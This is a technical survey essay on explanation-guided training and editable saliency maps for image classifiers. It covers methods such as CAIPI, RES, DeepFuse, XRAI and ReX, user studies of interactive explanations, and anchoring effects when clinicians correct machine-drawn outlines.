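The gradient penalty works only on models with usable derivatives. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposed CAIPI, a method that needs only the ability to retrain the model. CAIPI selects an unlabelled example, usually one the model is uncertain about, and shows the user the predicted label with a map from LIME. The user corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the map highlights irrelevant parts, the user marks them.

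For each marked part, CAIPI makes $c$ copies of the example in which that part has a different value and everything else is the same, including the label. Three marked parts and $c = 5$ give 15 new training examples. In the toy case, one copy might be the cardinal photograph with its background feature set to 0. The original model scores this copy at 3 and classifies it as "not cardinal", but the copy is labelled "cardinal". Retraining can fix this error by raising the weights of the beak and body. Copies with many different backgrounds and the same label push the background's weight towards zero, much as the gradient penalty does.

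How well this works depends a lot on what replaces the marked part. Teso and Kersting list three options: random values, an alternative value, or the same part of another training example from the same class. The last option looks unsuitable for correcting a shortcut. If most cardinals in the training photographs sit among similar leaves, replacing one cardinal's background with another's usually puts similar leaves back in the picture.

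Teso and Kersting tested the copies on small pictures of clothing, again with a patch in one corner whose shade revealed the label during training but not in the test. Accuracy was 48% with no corrections and 82% with one copy per training image. With more copies, it passed the gradient penalty's 85%. In a separate test on linear classifiers, the corrections clearly changed a classifier that favoured a few features. They had little effect on one that tended to spread its weight over many features, because it could keep using the wrong rule alongside the right one.

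All these corrections came from a program that marked every irrelevant part and never made a mistake. Teso and Kersting also ran a study with 17 students, who watched scripted training sessions without making any corrections and said whether they believed the system had learned the right rule.

Lee, Downey and colleagues (2020), in *LIMEADE*, used a similar method to let people give advice for a feature as well as against it. They built it into a public website that recommends computer science papers. The recommender compares papers by lists of numbers that a neural network computes from their titles and abstracts. Users can't usefully edit those numbers, so under each paper the site shows four terms that help explain the recommendation, each with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. When a user rates a term, the system finds the 100 papers in which it is most prominent, averages their numbers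 into one artificial paper, adds that paper to the user's ratings as liked or disliked, and retrains the recommender.

Twenty-one people who read computer science papers tried the site with and without the term buttons, for up to ten minutes each. All 21 said the buttons gave them more control, and 17 trusted the version with them more. They then rated new recommendations from both versions without knowing which was which. The version without the buttons did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant, so people can evidently feel in control of a system without getting better results from it.

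Two other tests were more favourable, and in both the advice helped most when the model had little else to learn from:

- Lee and colleagues replayed the logs of 30 feeds that visitors to the site had made. Adding the visitors' clicks on terms improved the ranking of papers, by a margin that shrank as the number of rated papers grew from 2 to 10. Over all sizes together the improvement was significant.
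- They also trained image classifiers, such as a giraffe detector, on one positive and one negative example. Adding another pair of images raised accuracy by an average of 8.21 percentage points. Using the same pair to give advice about which regions mattered raised it by 9.33. When the classifiers had started with ten examples, the advice brought no significant improvement. The advice was simulated from existing outlines of the objects.

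Lee and colleagues also found that the terms best explaining the recommendations were often the same from one paper to the next. One participant complained that after a few minutes there was hardly anything new to react to. A more varied set of terms would give users more to correct but would explain each recommendation less faithfully.

### Allowing for rough drawings

Unlike simulated corrections, people's drawings are inexact. *RES* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) lists three ways in which a drawing misleads training. First, its boundary is imprecise. Second, it is incomplete, because people stop once they have marked enough to make their point. Someone asked why a photograph shows wild nature, for example, might circle two wildflowers and skip the third. Third, each area is either marked or unmarked, whereas the model's map has many shades.

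RES lets the user mark some pixels as important ($F = 1$) and others as unimportant ($C = 1$). With $H = F - C$, each pixel has a target of 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means unmarked. In simplified notation, the explanation loss for one image is

$$L_{\text{exp}} = \max\big\{0,\ \lVert \hat M - H\rVert_{H\neq 0} - \alpha\big\} + d\big(M,\ h(F,C)\big)_{H\neq 0}$$

$M$ is the model's map and $\hat M$ is a version of it with only two values, 1 above a threshold and −1 below. The first term counts disagreements between $\hat M$ and the drawing, but ignores them up to a tolerance $\alpha$. The second measures the distance $d$ between $M$ and a softened drawing $h(F,C)$, so a pixel near the edge of the user's line gets an intermediate target. The RES-G variant softens the drawing with a fixed blur, while the RES-L variant learns how to soften it. The subscript $H \neq 0$ restricts both terms to marked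 pixels, so neither penalizes the model for relying on the wildflower that the user skipped or on a background that nobody marked as unimportant.

Gao and colleagues compared RES with two earlier methods that take drawings literally, training on only 100 images per task and testing on 750. For telling men from women, accuracy was 68.4% without drawings, 69.3% and 70.0% with the earlier methods, and 71.3% with RES-G. For telling nature from cities, it rose from 93.4% without drawings to 95.9%. The maps changed more than the answers. In the first task, the overlap between the model's map and people's drawings rose from 0.14 to 0.23, measured by intersection over union, which divides the area two regions share by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. With only 10 or 20 training images, the two earlier methods were less accurate than training without drawings, probably because the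 models fitted the errors in the drawings.

Precise outlines may not be worth the effort. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) used plain rectangles around objects. Drawing them on 25 images, 1% of one training set, increased the share of the map's total attribution inside the rectangles by up to 23 percentage points. With a suitable explanation loss, the method also worked when the rectangles were much too large. These figures measure where the attribution falls and are weak evidence about accuracy.

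### DeepFuse

In most of this work, researchers supplied the corrections and ran the training. In *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) built DeepFuse, an interface that takes a developer through the whole process. They first interviewed five industry practitioners, who said that checking maps one at a time was exhausting and that they often couldn't act on what they found. One wished for a drawing tool that would guide a network towards features it had missed.

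The developer loads a trained classifier and a set of validation images, and DeepFuse makes a Grad-CAM map for each image. So that the developer doesn't have to open every map, a second network, Mask R-CNN, detects 80 types of object in the images. DeepFuse lists the types found in the highlighted areas, most frequent first, and the developer ticks the relevant ones. For a classifier of men and women, the developer might tick "person" but not "tie" or "bicycle". DeepFuse uses these choices to sort the maps into "reasonable" and "unreasonable", separately for right and wrong answers. The developer can change the sorting with a click, for a single image or a whole group.

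For each unreasonable map, DeepFuse shows the current map beside a suggested replacement, an outline of the relevant object generated by Mask R-CNN. The developer accepts the outline or redraws it. The system then retrains the classifier with RES-G. This takes at least a few hours, so DeepFuse cannot show the effect of an edit while the developer is still drawing. After retraining, a dashboard compares the old and new models. It divides the images into four groups according to whether the answer was accurate and whether the map was reasonable. An accurate answer with an unreasonable map counts as a lucky guess.

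Sun and colleagues tested DeepFuse with 12 people who build such networks. Eight rated themselves experienced, three intermediate and one a beginner. The classifier had to tell men from women in 2,000 photographs of single people, and Sun and colleagues had planted a shortcut, a green star in the top left corner:

| Set | Photographs | With a star |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | 167, all men |
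| Validation | 500 | 250, all women |
| Test | 500 | 250, all women |

The classifier learned that a star meant a man. It was right on 74% of photographs without stars, but on the validation set it mistook 77.6% of the women for men. Participants spent an average of 25 minutes finding and correcting unreasonable maps. The retraining ran overnight, and they came back the next day to inspect the results on the test set:

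| Model | Accuracy | Overlap with the person | Maps rated reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 0.12 | 51.8% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 79.0% | 0.26 | 79.4% |
| After training on corrected maps (average of 12) | 82.95% | 0.39 | 89.55% |

All 12 participants' models beat ordinary fine-tuning, which here means further training with the prediction loss alone. But ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 31.4 of the 35.4 points of improvement in accuracy, and the corrected maps for about 4. The two contributed about equally to the improvement in overlap with the person, which is less surprising because the corrected maps trained the models to match outlines of people.

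Sun and colleagues do not say which images ordinary fine-tuning used, but they were probably from the validation set, where a star always means a woman. The participants' corrections were on validation images. Fine-tuning on the original training photographs would have kept rewarding the rule that a star means a man, which would not obviously explain the surprising jump in accuracy to 79.0%, higher than the original model's accuracy on photographs without stars.

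The test set follows the same pattern. Half of its photographs have a star, and all of those show women, so a model that had only reversed its shortcut could do very well. The same is true of the models trained on corrected maps, if they learned from the same images, although the penalty should have discouraged them from using the star. We therefore can't tell from the accuracy figures whether either kind of model stopped relying on it. We could have if the test set had put stars on randomly chosen people, much as Ross and colleagues randomised the shade of their grey squares.

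It is also unclear how much the participants contributed, because the experiment had no condition in which Mask R-CNN's outlines were used for retraining without anyone checking them. Mask R-CNN recognises people, so it could have proposed good corrections for many images by itself. The participants would matter more where no existing network can outline the right area. Ordinary fine-tuning also seems to have produced a single model, so it is unknown how much its accuracy would vary between training runs.

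The participants liked DeepFuse. On average, they gave 6.4 out of 7 to the statement that adjusting maps can be effective in building future models. They were less sure that DeepFuse improved accuracy more than their current methods, giving that statement an average of 5.5, and two preferred their own methods. Five raised concerns about larger datasets, and six said that deciding where the highlighted area should be was subjective.

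### Corrections from specialists

That subjectivity is a bigger problem in medicine, where fewer people can identify the right region and they may disagree. One solution is to collect several drawings for the same image. *DUE* (2024), which extends training on corrected maps to three-dimensional data, describes MAGI, which uses a generative model to combine multiple noisy and incomplete drawings.

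Another approach is to give the tools to the specialists who will use the model. In *A Human–AI interaction paradigm and its application to rhinocytology* (2024), Desolda, Dimauro and colleagues redesigned an AI tool for rhinocytology, the microscopic study of cells from the lining of the nose. Their version explains its decisions and lets users with no AI background start a simple retraining. They tested it with rhinocytologists.

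In *Explanation-Driven Interventions for Artificial Intelligence Model Customization*, Esposito, Calvano and colleagues (2025) let users edit the explanation itself to influence the model's future predictions. They present this as end-user development, which means letting non-programmers adapt their own software. Researchers have since outlined a similar system for genetic diagnosis, in which clinicians would correct or override attributions and the system would log each change for retraining.

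In DeepFuse, a developer corrects a whole batch and then sees test results before deciding whether to keep the new model. If a clinic's software instead retrains on clinicians' corrections as they come in, an edit to one patient's explanation may affect the answers for later patients. Someone therefore has to check the updated model on cases that nobody edited.

Some of the newest methods don't use human drawings. A second network learns to mask parts of each image while the classifier is training, and the objective pulls the classifier's attributions towards the unmasked parts. This saves annotation work, but it removes the person who might have objected to the green star. If the star went with one class throughout the training data, the labels alone would not train the masking network to hide it.

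## What makes a good starting region?

An editable map needs a starting region to show before the user's first click. In a prediction-time edit, this region also determines what the model uses at first, so leaving out something the answer depends on changes the answer before the user has done anything. In a training edit, the starting region is the first draft of the correction, so any part the user doesn't change goes into the training data.

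### One answer, two sufficient regions

Suppose a model labels an image "cardinal" if the beak and either the crest or the breast are visible. A photograph shows all three, along with wings and leaves that don't affect the label.

The simplest method removes one part at a time and marks each part whose removal changes the answer. Removing just the crest or just the breast doesn't change it, because the other still supports the answer, so the map marks only the beak. But the beak alone doesn't produce the answer "cardinal", so a user who starts from this map starts with the wrong answer.

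Shapley values handle this better. They come from adding the parts to an empty picture in each of the six possible orders and crediting whichever part completes the answer. The crest completes it only in the order beak, crest, breast, and the breast only in the order beak, breast, crest. The beak completes it in the other four, so the values are 2/3 for the beak and 1/6 each for the crest and the breast.

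Even so, no threshold on these values gives the smallest region that works. A threshold above 1/6 keeps only the beak, which is not enough, and one below 1/6 keeps all three parts when two are enough.

A *sufficient region* is a part of the input that is enough by itself for the model to give the same answer. I call a sufficient region smallest only if dropping any part of it would change the answer.

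There are two such regions here, the beak with the crest and the beak with the breast, so a map that shows only one is incomplete.

### How to compute the candidates

The user could start with a blank map and add every part by hand. This needs no computation and favours no region, but a blank map contains no information about the model, and the model's output for an empty picture means little.

A system can instead start from the model's own map, such as a Grad-CAM map, keeping only the highest-scoring cells. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, measured how often such a region is sufficient. They divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and showed parts of each photograph to VGGNet, an older convolutional network. A region counted as sufficient if the network kept at least 90% of its original confidence. The ten highest-scoring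 patches of a Grad-CAM map, about a fifth of the picture, were sufficient for about half of the photographs. A search over combinations of patches found a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer for about 80%. So for roughly three photographs out of ten, Grad-CAM's top ten patches were insufficient even though a different set of ten or fewer would have been enough.

#### Ranked segments

Grid cells cut across objects, so another approach divides the picture along its visible edges and ranks the pieces. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) does this in three steps.

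First, a standard algorithm groups similar neighbouring pixels into segments. XRAI runs it at six scales so that the result doesn't depend on one setting. The resulting segments overlap.

Second, XRAI computes an attribution for every pixel with integrated gradients, a method that gradually turns a baseline image $x'$ into the real image $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$A_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

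$F$ is the model's score for the class. If the baseline is black, the first factor is zero for every black pixel, so a black beetle gets no attribution however much it affects the score. XRAI therefore uses both a black and a white baseline.

Third, it builds up a region $M$ by repeatedly adding the segment $s$ with the highest attribution per unit of new area:

$$g_s = \frac{\sum_{i\in s\setminus M} A_i}{\text{area}(s\setminus M)}$$

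Segments are ranked in the order they are added, with the highest attribution per pixel first. A segment of 200 pixels with a total attribution of 10 (0.05 per pixel) therefore ranks above one of 1,000 pixels with a total of 30 (0.03 per pixel). In a photograph of goldfinches, the top-ranked 3% of the area covered one bird and the top 10% covered two.

Adding up attributions over segments also smooths out errors in single pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues simulated models in which two inputs were equally vital to the score, and integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them an attribution of zero.

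XRAI's ranking doesn't include a stopping point, so someone has to choose an area, such as 5% or 10% of the image. A score threshold may not carry over from one picture to the next, because XRAI's values aren't comparable between examples, as *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) points out. That project used XRAI to explain a model's predictions about whether people would see part of a phone screen as tappable. The maps took practice to read. For instance, they could highlight text beside a button because it influenced the prediction about the button, and a newcomer could easily conclude that the text itself was tappable.

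Newer segmentation models can supply the pieces. The best known, the Segment Anything Model (SAM), outlines an object when a user clicks on it or draws a box around it. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *FocalClick-XL*, describe how SAM can also segment a whole picture automatically from a dense grid of points, though its design gives up some fine detail to limit computation. SAM's segments contain no information about the classifier, so a system still has to rank them, either by adding up the attributions in each segment, as XRAI does, or by removing segments and rerunning the classifier.

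#### Smallest sufficient regions

Two well-known methods search for a sufficient region directly. Both need only the model's outputs.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, work backwards from the full input. Their method repeatedly masks the part whose removal lowers the model's score least, until nothing is left. It then restores the parts in reverse order until the score is back above a chosen threshold $\tau$. The restored parts form a sufficient input subset. For a picture of 49 patches, the masking takes 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 runs of the model.

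The method masks the whole subset it has found and searches what remains for more evidence. It stops when the remainder no longer supports the answer. In one beer review, it found three separate sets of words that were each enough for a model to predict a high aroma score.

This procedure cannot return two regions that share a part. In the cardinal example, it might find the beak and breast first. Once it masks them, only the crest, wings and leaves remain, and the search ends with one region. It misses the second way of reaching "cardinal" because that also needs the beak.

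ReX, a tool from Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, starts with large blocks and refines them:

1. Divide the picture at random into four rectangles and run the model on every combination of them. There are 15 combinations, one of which is the whole picture, so this takes 14 new runs.
2. Give each rectangle a responsibility score. If the smallest sufficient combination that includes it has $k$ rectangles, the score is $1/k$. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) gives the example of a part that is sufficient only together with four others, which scores 1/5. A part with no influence scores 0 and drops out.
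3. Divide the rectangles that matter into four again, and continue until they contain only a few pixels.
4. Repeat the process from other random divisions, such as 20 of them, and average the scores.
5. Add pixels to an empty picture from the highest score down, and stop when the model gives its original answer.

Chockler and colleagues report that the final regions average 3 to 5% of the picture. Random restarts are needed because a single division gives only a crude map. In a photograph of a bus with a person in front of it, the scores eventually concentrated around the rear tyre, which alone was enough for the answer "bus".

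Finding the exact smallest region is computationally intractable, so ReX approximates it. The cardinal example suggests one way the result can be too large. Each of the three parts belongs to a sufficient pair, so by the definition in step 2 they all score 1/2. If step 5 added the crest and the breast first, it would still need the beak and would return all three.

"Sufficient" can also be a weak requirement. ReX only requires that the model's top answer stay the same, and *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) notes that the model's confidence is sometimes very low on such a region. The 90% rule that Shitole and colleagues used is stricter. Whether a region is sufficient also depends on what replaces the rest of the picture. Shitole and colleagues found sufficient regions of a given size for more photographs when they blurred the rest than when they blacked it out.

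#### Object outlines

A detector such as Mask R-CNN, which DeepFuse uses to suggest boundaries, can outline the bird. The outline is tidy and easy to recognise, but the detector is a separate network that takes no input from the classifier, so it would draw the same outline even if the classifier relied entirely on the leaves.

An outline may not be sufficient. In the toy bird classifier, the beak and body together score 3, below the threshold of 4, so keeping only the bird changes the answer. The smallest sufficient region is the beak with the background, which scores 5. That region looks odd, but it would show the user the shortcut.

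### Refining a supplied map

The starting map matters to algorithms as well as to people. Kikuchi, Uchida and colleagues (2022), in *BOREx*, take a map from any other method and improve it by experimenting on the model. Their method treats the supplied map as a first guess about the importance of each pixel and keeps track of how uncertain each guess is. It then repeats three steps:

1. Choose a square of the picture that is either probably important or still very uncertain.
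2. Run the model once with only that square visible and once with only that square hidden. The first confidence minus the second is the measured importance.
3. Update the estimate for the square and, to a lesser extent, for its surroundings, on the assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar importance.

The final map averages the estimates from squares of different sizes and gives small squares more weight, because they locate importance more precisely.

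In the cardinal example, with confidences of 0 or 1, a square that covers both the beak and the crest measures 1 − 0 = 1. The beak alone measures 0 − 0 = 0, and the crest alone measures 0 − 1 = −1, the same as a patch of leaves. BOREx can therefore credit the crest only by testing a square large enough to cover both.

Kikuchi and colleagues tested BOREx on a ResNet-152 classifier. They scored each map by adding pixels to a black picture in the map's order of importance and recording the model's confidence as they went. By this measure, BOREx improved maps from two established methods, Grad-CAM++ and RISE. It took about nine seconds per picture.

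Over all pictures, BOREx did not do significantly better on this measure with a supplied map than without one. A supplied map did help when only lower-quality starting maps were considered, perhaps because a good map leaves little to improve. A very bad map did harm, as in one photograph of an aeroplane where the RISE map gave the ground a high score. After refinement, BOREx marked the ground along with the aeroplane, because the search had a fixed number of steps and used too many of them near the bad first guess.

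BOREx could start from a user's drawing, though Kikuchi and colleagues tested it only with maps from algorithms. It would then change the drawing to fit the model's behaviour, which is the reverse of a training edit.

### Showing more than one region

Shitole and colleagues designed structured attention graphs for pictures like the one of the cardinal. They search for sufficient regions by starting with several promising patches, adding one patch at a time to each, and keeping the combinations that give the model the highest confidence. They then pick three regions that overlap as little as possible and place them at the top of the graph. Below each region, the graph shows what remains after removing one patch, then another, with the model's confidence at every step.

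For the cardinal, the graph would show "beak and crest" beside "beak and breast", and removing the beak would make the confidence drop sharply in both branches. The user could then see that the beak is essential and that the crest and breast are interchangeable.

It is unclear how many photographs have such alternatives. Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two sufficient regions per photograph if the regions may not overlap, and about five if they may share one patch. But they also report that their widest search found only one region for 79% of photographs without overlap and for 59% with one shared patch, which doesn't fit those averages. In both sets of figures, allowing a shared patch reveals more alternatives, and Carter and colleagues' method would miss these extra ones.

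Structured attention graphs helped people predict which images would get higher confidence from the model. In a study that involved no editing, sixty engineering students each saw ten photographs and chose which of two partly covered versions would get the higher confidence. They averaged 8.6 right out of 10 with a structured attention graph, compared with 5.3 for Grad-CAM and 5.4 for I-GOS, another heatmap method. Guessing would give 5. The task suited the graphs because they show the effect of missing patches and heatmaps don't. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) also makes clear that the pictures had more than one explanation.

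Another 40 students used reduced versions of the graph. Those who saw only the sufficient regions, without the branches below them, did significantly worse than those who saw the full graph. People therefore need to see what happens when a part is removed, as well as the list of alternatives. A prediction-time edit would let them find this out for themselves.

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, developed MultEX, a tool that finds several sufficient regions per picture. A stricter kind of region must be sufficient and must also change the answer when it is removed. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calls this a complete explanation and notes that it is generally larger. For a model that accepts either a red crest or a red wing, the complete explanation contains both, so it reveals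 the alternative. For the model that needs a beak, removing the beak and crest already changes the answer, so that pair counts as complete and does not reveal the breast as an alternative.

### What to look for, and what conflicts

These examples suggest six criteria for a starting region:

- It should be faithful, so that the user is correcting the model's actual reasons.
- It should be sufficient, so that the first answer on the screen is the one the user wants to examine.
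- It should be small, because a region that covers most of the picture explains little.
- It should consist of parts a person can name, since nobody can decide whether an unrecognisable scatter of pixels ought to matter.
- It should be cheap to correct.
- It should be open about alternatives.

| Starting region | Depends on the model | Sufficient | Small | Nameable parts | Cheap to correct | Shows alternatives |
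|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank map | No | No | Empty | None yet | No, the user draws everything | No |
| Model's map, cut at a threshold | Yes | Often not | Adjustable | Sometimes | Depends on its shape | No |
| Ranked segments | Yes | Only if someone checks | Adjustable | Often | Yes, by clicking segments | No |
| Smallest sufficient region | Yes | Yes, for the chosen filling | Yes | Often not | No, if it is scattered | Only if the search returns several |
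| Object outline | No | Not always | No | Yes | Yes | No |

No candidate meets all six. The sharpest conflict is between small, sufficient regions and nameable parts. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) found that networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, could classify pictures confidently with 95% of the pixels masked, even though people could see nothing meaningful in the remaining 5%. Those pixels were real evidence in that the same patterns predicted the labels in the benchmark's test pictures. A map of them would be faithful, sufficient and small, but a birdwatcher would not know what to do with it.

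Small regions can also hide shortcuts. Kapishnikov and colleagues preferred to rank the whole picture partly because the smallest sufficient region leaves out less important areas that may still be a problem. If the beak and crest are enough for "cardinal", the region won't include leaves that raise the score a little in this photograph but might decide the answer in a less clear one.

As a compromise, a system could search for sufficient regions among segments instead of pixels. Six segments (beak, crest, breast, wings, tail and leaves) have only 64 combinations, so the system could test them all and list every smallest sufficient region. The result would depend on the segmentation. If one segment covered the bird's whole head, the head would be sufficient alone, and the breast would disappear from the list because adding it to the head would be unnecessary. Chockler and colleagues criticise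 LIME for the same dependence, since it never refines the segments it starts with.

### Anchoring on the first suggestion

People who start from a suggestion tend to end up close to it, an effect called anchoring. No study appears to have given users different starting regions for the same explanation map and compared the results. The nearest evidence comes from people correcting outlines drawn by a machine.

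Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, asked two experienced oncologists to outline organs on scans from scratch. At least two months later, the oncologists corrected outlines that commercial software had drawn on the same scans. A panel of three specialists agreed on a reference outline. The measure was the Dice score, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. These are the scores for the prostate, the target of the radiation:

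| Outline | Match with the reference |
|---|---|
| Software, uncorrected | 0.74 |
| Software, corrected by each oncologist | 0.81 and 0.80 |
| Drawn from scratch by each oncologist | 0.85 and 0.83 |

Corrections improved the software's outlines but left them less accurate than the ones the same oncologists drew by hand. The two oncologists' agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.89. So agreement can rise while accuracy falls, because both people stay close to the same suggestion. For the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, where the software did well, the corrected outlines overlapped with the reference about as much as the hand-drawn ones, or slightly more.

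Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have trusted the software too much, or may have deliberately stopped when the outline was good enough. The second explanation has some support, since treatment plans based on the different outlines all met the hospital's criteria. But the study included only two oncologists and one program, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

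Ionescu, Ráduly and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography*, found a similar pattern for air spaces in the skull. For the sphenoid sinus, their AI model's masks had a Dice score of 0.93 to 0.94 against experts' corrected versions, but only 0.83 to 0.85 against masks that experts drew independently. If experts had corrected the AI masks all the way to what they would have drawn themselves, the first score should have been closer to 0.84. Ordinary disagreement doesn't obviously explain the gap, since two experts working independently agreed at 0.91. For the mastoid, a bone behind the ear, the gap was larger, with scores of 0.95 to 0.97 compared with 0.81, but two independent experts agreed only at 0.80, so a wide range of masks may be defensible.

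Not every study finds a bias. *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool* reports a blind test that detected none. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, a review of 25 studies by Darby, Kilgour and colleagues (2026), found that people who edit machine outlines generally differ less from one another, though the benefit is limited in complex anatomy. Starting from a suggestion also saves time. The review puts the saving at 30 to 40%, and Ionescu and colleagues measured more than 80%.

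How much people correct depends on the effort, the quality of the suggestion and their attitude:

- In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors than there were, which saved them work. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors. Paying the best performers extra made no meaningful difference.
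- Chen and Zhao report that users tend to throw a suggested mask away if its intersection over union with the right one is below 75%. Below that point, a bad start may be no better than a blank one.
- In *Large-scale interactive object segmentation with human annotators* (2019), 100 annotators made more than 5 million corrections. They usually fixed the largest error first, then went on to tiny details when they could have accepted the mask. It is easier to click on something wrong than to decide that a mask is good enough.
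- *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* found that hospital staff edited machine outlines less after about two months, and then left around 40% of them unchanged. Staff said they had learned to make only the edits that could affect treatment.

All of these tasks have a right answer, such as the actual edge of a patient's prostate, or at least one that a panel can agree on. The right region of an explanation map, however, depends on whether the user wants to describe what the model used or specify what it should use. Users who stay close to a sufficient region will probably produce maps near the model's actual evidence. But if they stay close to an object outline, a training edit will mostly teach the classifier to match the detector, even though the system records the outline as the user's correction.

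## What guidance do users need while they edit?

A user who has a good starting region still has to decide what to change and work out what the result means. In 2025, Panigrahi and colleagues studied how people do this with explanations of a bird classifier. Their 24 participants all had an academic or research affiliation. There were six participants for each combination of high or low experience with machine learning and high or low experience with birds.

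Each participant tried 12 mock-up explanations for about two minutes apiece and named the parts of the bird that had mattered most and least. The mock-ups covered three types of explanation: a heatmap, a bar chart of concepts such as "wings", and a set of prototypes, which are important regions from training photographs. Each type came in a static version and in three versions with a control:

- *Filtering* is a slider that hides or shows parts of the explanation according to their importance.
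- *Overlays* appear when the user points at something. On a heatmap, they show the name of the nearest part of the bird. On the concept chart, they show where the concept is in the photograph.
- *Counterfactuals* let the user edit the photograph. Six menus, one for each of six parts of the bird, offer the original and one alternative, such as a red wing or a blue one. The explanation and the prediction update if the edit affects them.

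Filtering and overlays change only the display, while counterfactuals change the input. Nobody in the study redrew a map, so it is only indirect evidence about map editing.

At the end, participants rated the static version and the three controls on five-point scales. They agreed more strongly that there was too much information with counterfactuals than with any of the others (p < 0.01). They found it easier to connect the explanation to parts of the photograph with overlays than with any of the others (p < 0.01). In general, they preferred overlays to static explanations (p < 0.01) and to counterfactuals (p = 0.02). When they imagined learning about a new species, they ranked overlays significantly above only the static version.

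Six menus with two options each give 2⁶ = 64 possible photographs. Twelve participants found the counterfactuals overwhelming, and eleven struggled to separate the effects of different edits. Most dealt with this by changing one part, looking at the result, and changing it back before trying another. They did this in 61 of the 72 trials with counterfactuals.

Image edits were the most tiring control, but 20 of the 24 participants said that counterfactuals helped them understand the model's reasoning. The static concept charts had confused 16 participants, and six participants came to read them more accurately by editing the photograph and watching the bars move.

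### Independent controls, fewer edits, a better default

Panigrahi and colleagues make three recommendations. The first is to avoid controls whose effects depend on one another, perhaps by allowing only one edit at a time. If the user changes the wing and the beak together and the prediction changes, either edit could be the cause.

Changing one part at a time can mislead users, because the effect of one part may depend on the others. If either the crest or the breast is enough for the model's answer, as in the cardinal example, a user who removes them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. With six menus, this rule shows the user the original photograph and six edited versions, but not the other 57 combinations. A better version of the rule might let the user keep an edit and change one part at a time from there. The user could then remove the crest, keep that edit, and see that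 removing the breast as well changes the answer.

The second recommendation is to limit the possible edits and the resulting explanations to a range that users can explore fully. This matters even more for editable maps, because a grid of 49 patches, like the one in CHM-Corr++, allows 2⁴⁹ selections, or about 563 trillion. Grouping the patches into six named segments reduces that to 64, which was already a lot for participants who had two minutes.

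Whoever chooses the available edits also limits what users can discover. All six menus in the mock-ups concerned parts of the bird, so no participant could have used them to find out that a classifier relied on the background. Limits can also make users feel less in control. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) describes Atelier, a system in which an AI model turns a request into controls for editing a picture. Twelve image-editing practitioners strongly preferred the AI-generated controls and made more adjustments by hand with them, but felt significantly less in control, apparently because the AI had decided which actions were available. One remedy is to let users add a control that the system left out, such as a segment for the leaves.

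The third recommendation is a static default view that is enough on its own for a first interpretation, since some users won't want to use the controls. For an editable map, the default view includes the starting region, and the popularity of overlays suggests it should also name the parts the region covers.

These recommendations come from preferences and comments. Panigrahi and colleagues did not show that any control made people better at the task, and they warn that users might keep editing until the explanation fits what they already believe.

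### CoExplain: help with editing rules

Chen and colleagues studied what help people want when they can change the model itself. Their system, CoExplain (2026), shows a model's reasoning as a decision tree, a flowchart of tests, such as whether the living area is above a certain size, that ends in a prediction.

Before building it, they gave 14 university students a basic editor and asked them to write rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. The students saw a guideline rule for each task and an indicator of how accurate their own rule was. Most preferred rules that made sense to them, even when the guideline was more accurate. One said that the more she focused on accuracy, the less she used logic.

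The students did want help with details. They often asked about thresholds, such as the normal range for resting blood pressure. Some suspected that their rules were incomplete but didn't know where to improve them, and they wanted suggestions that kept the core of what they had written. Without such help, repeated editing often stalled. One student threw out her rules after four rounds and started again.

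CoExplain has three modes:

1. *Read.* A neural network makes the predictions. CoExplain trains a decision tree to imitate the network's answers and shows the tree to the user.
2. *Write.* The user edits the tree, and CoExplain converts it into a neural network with the same structure. Each test becomes a pair of units, one for "true" and one for "false". If $p$ and $q$ are 1 for tests that succeed and 0 for tests that fail, the next layer computes "both are true" as $\max(0,\ p+q-1)$. The output layer combines different routes to the same prediction by adding them up and capping the sum at 1.
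3. *Enhance.* CoExplain retrains this network on data and shows the resulting tree beside the user's own. The user can accept all of it, parts of it or none. A cautious setting adjusts only the thresholds, and a bolder one can also add, remove or rearrange tests.

To make retraining possible, CoExplain replaces the hard true-or-false step with a smooth one. Training can then move a threshold gradually, for example from 5 to 5.5. The objective is

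$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda_b L_{\text{behaviour}} + \lambda_t L_{\text{topology}}$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises predictions that differ from those of the user's own tree, and the third penalises changes to the tree's structure. This resembles training with an explanation loss, except that users set $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_t$ themselves, with two sliders for how similar the new tree should be to theirs.

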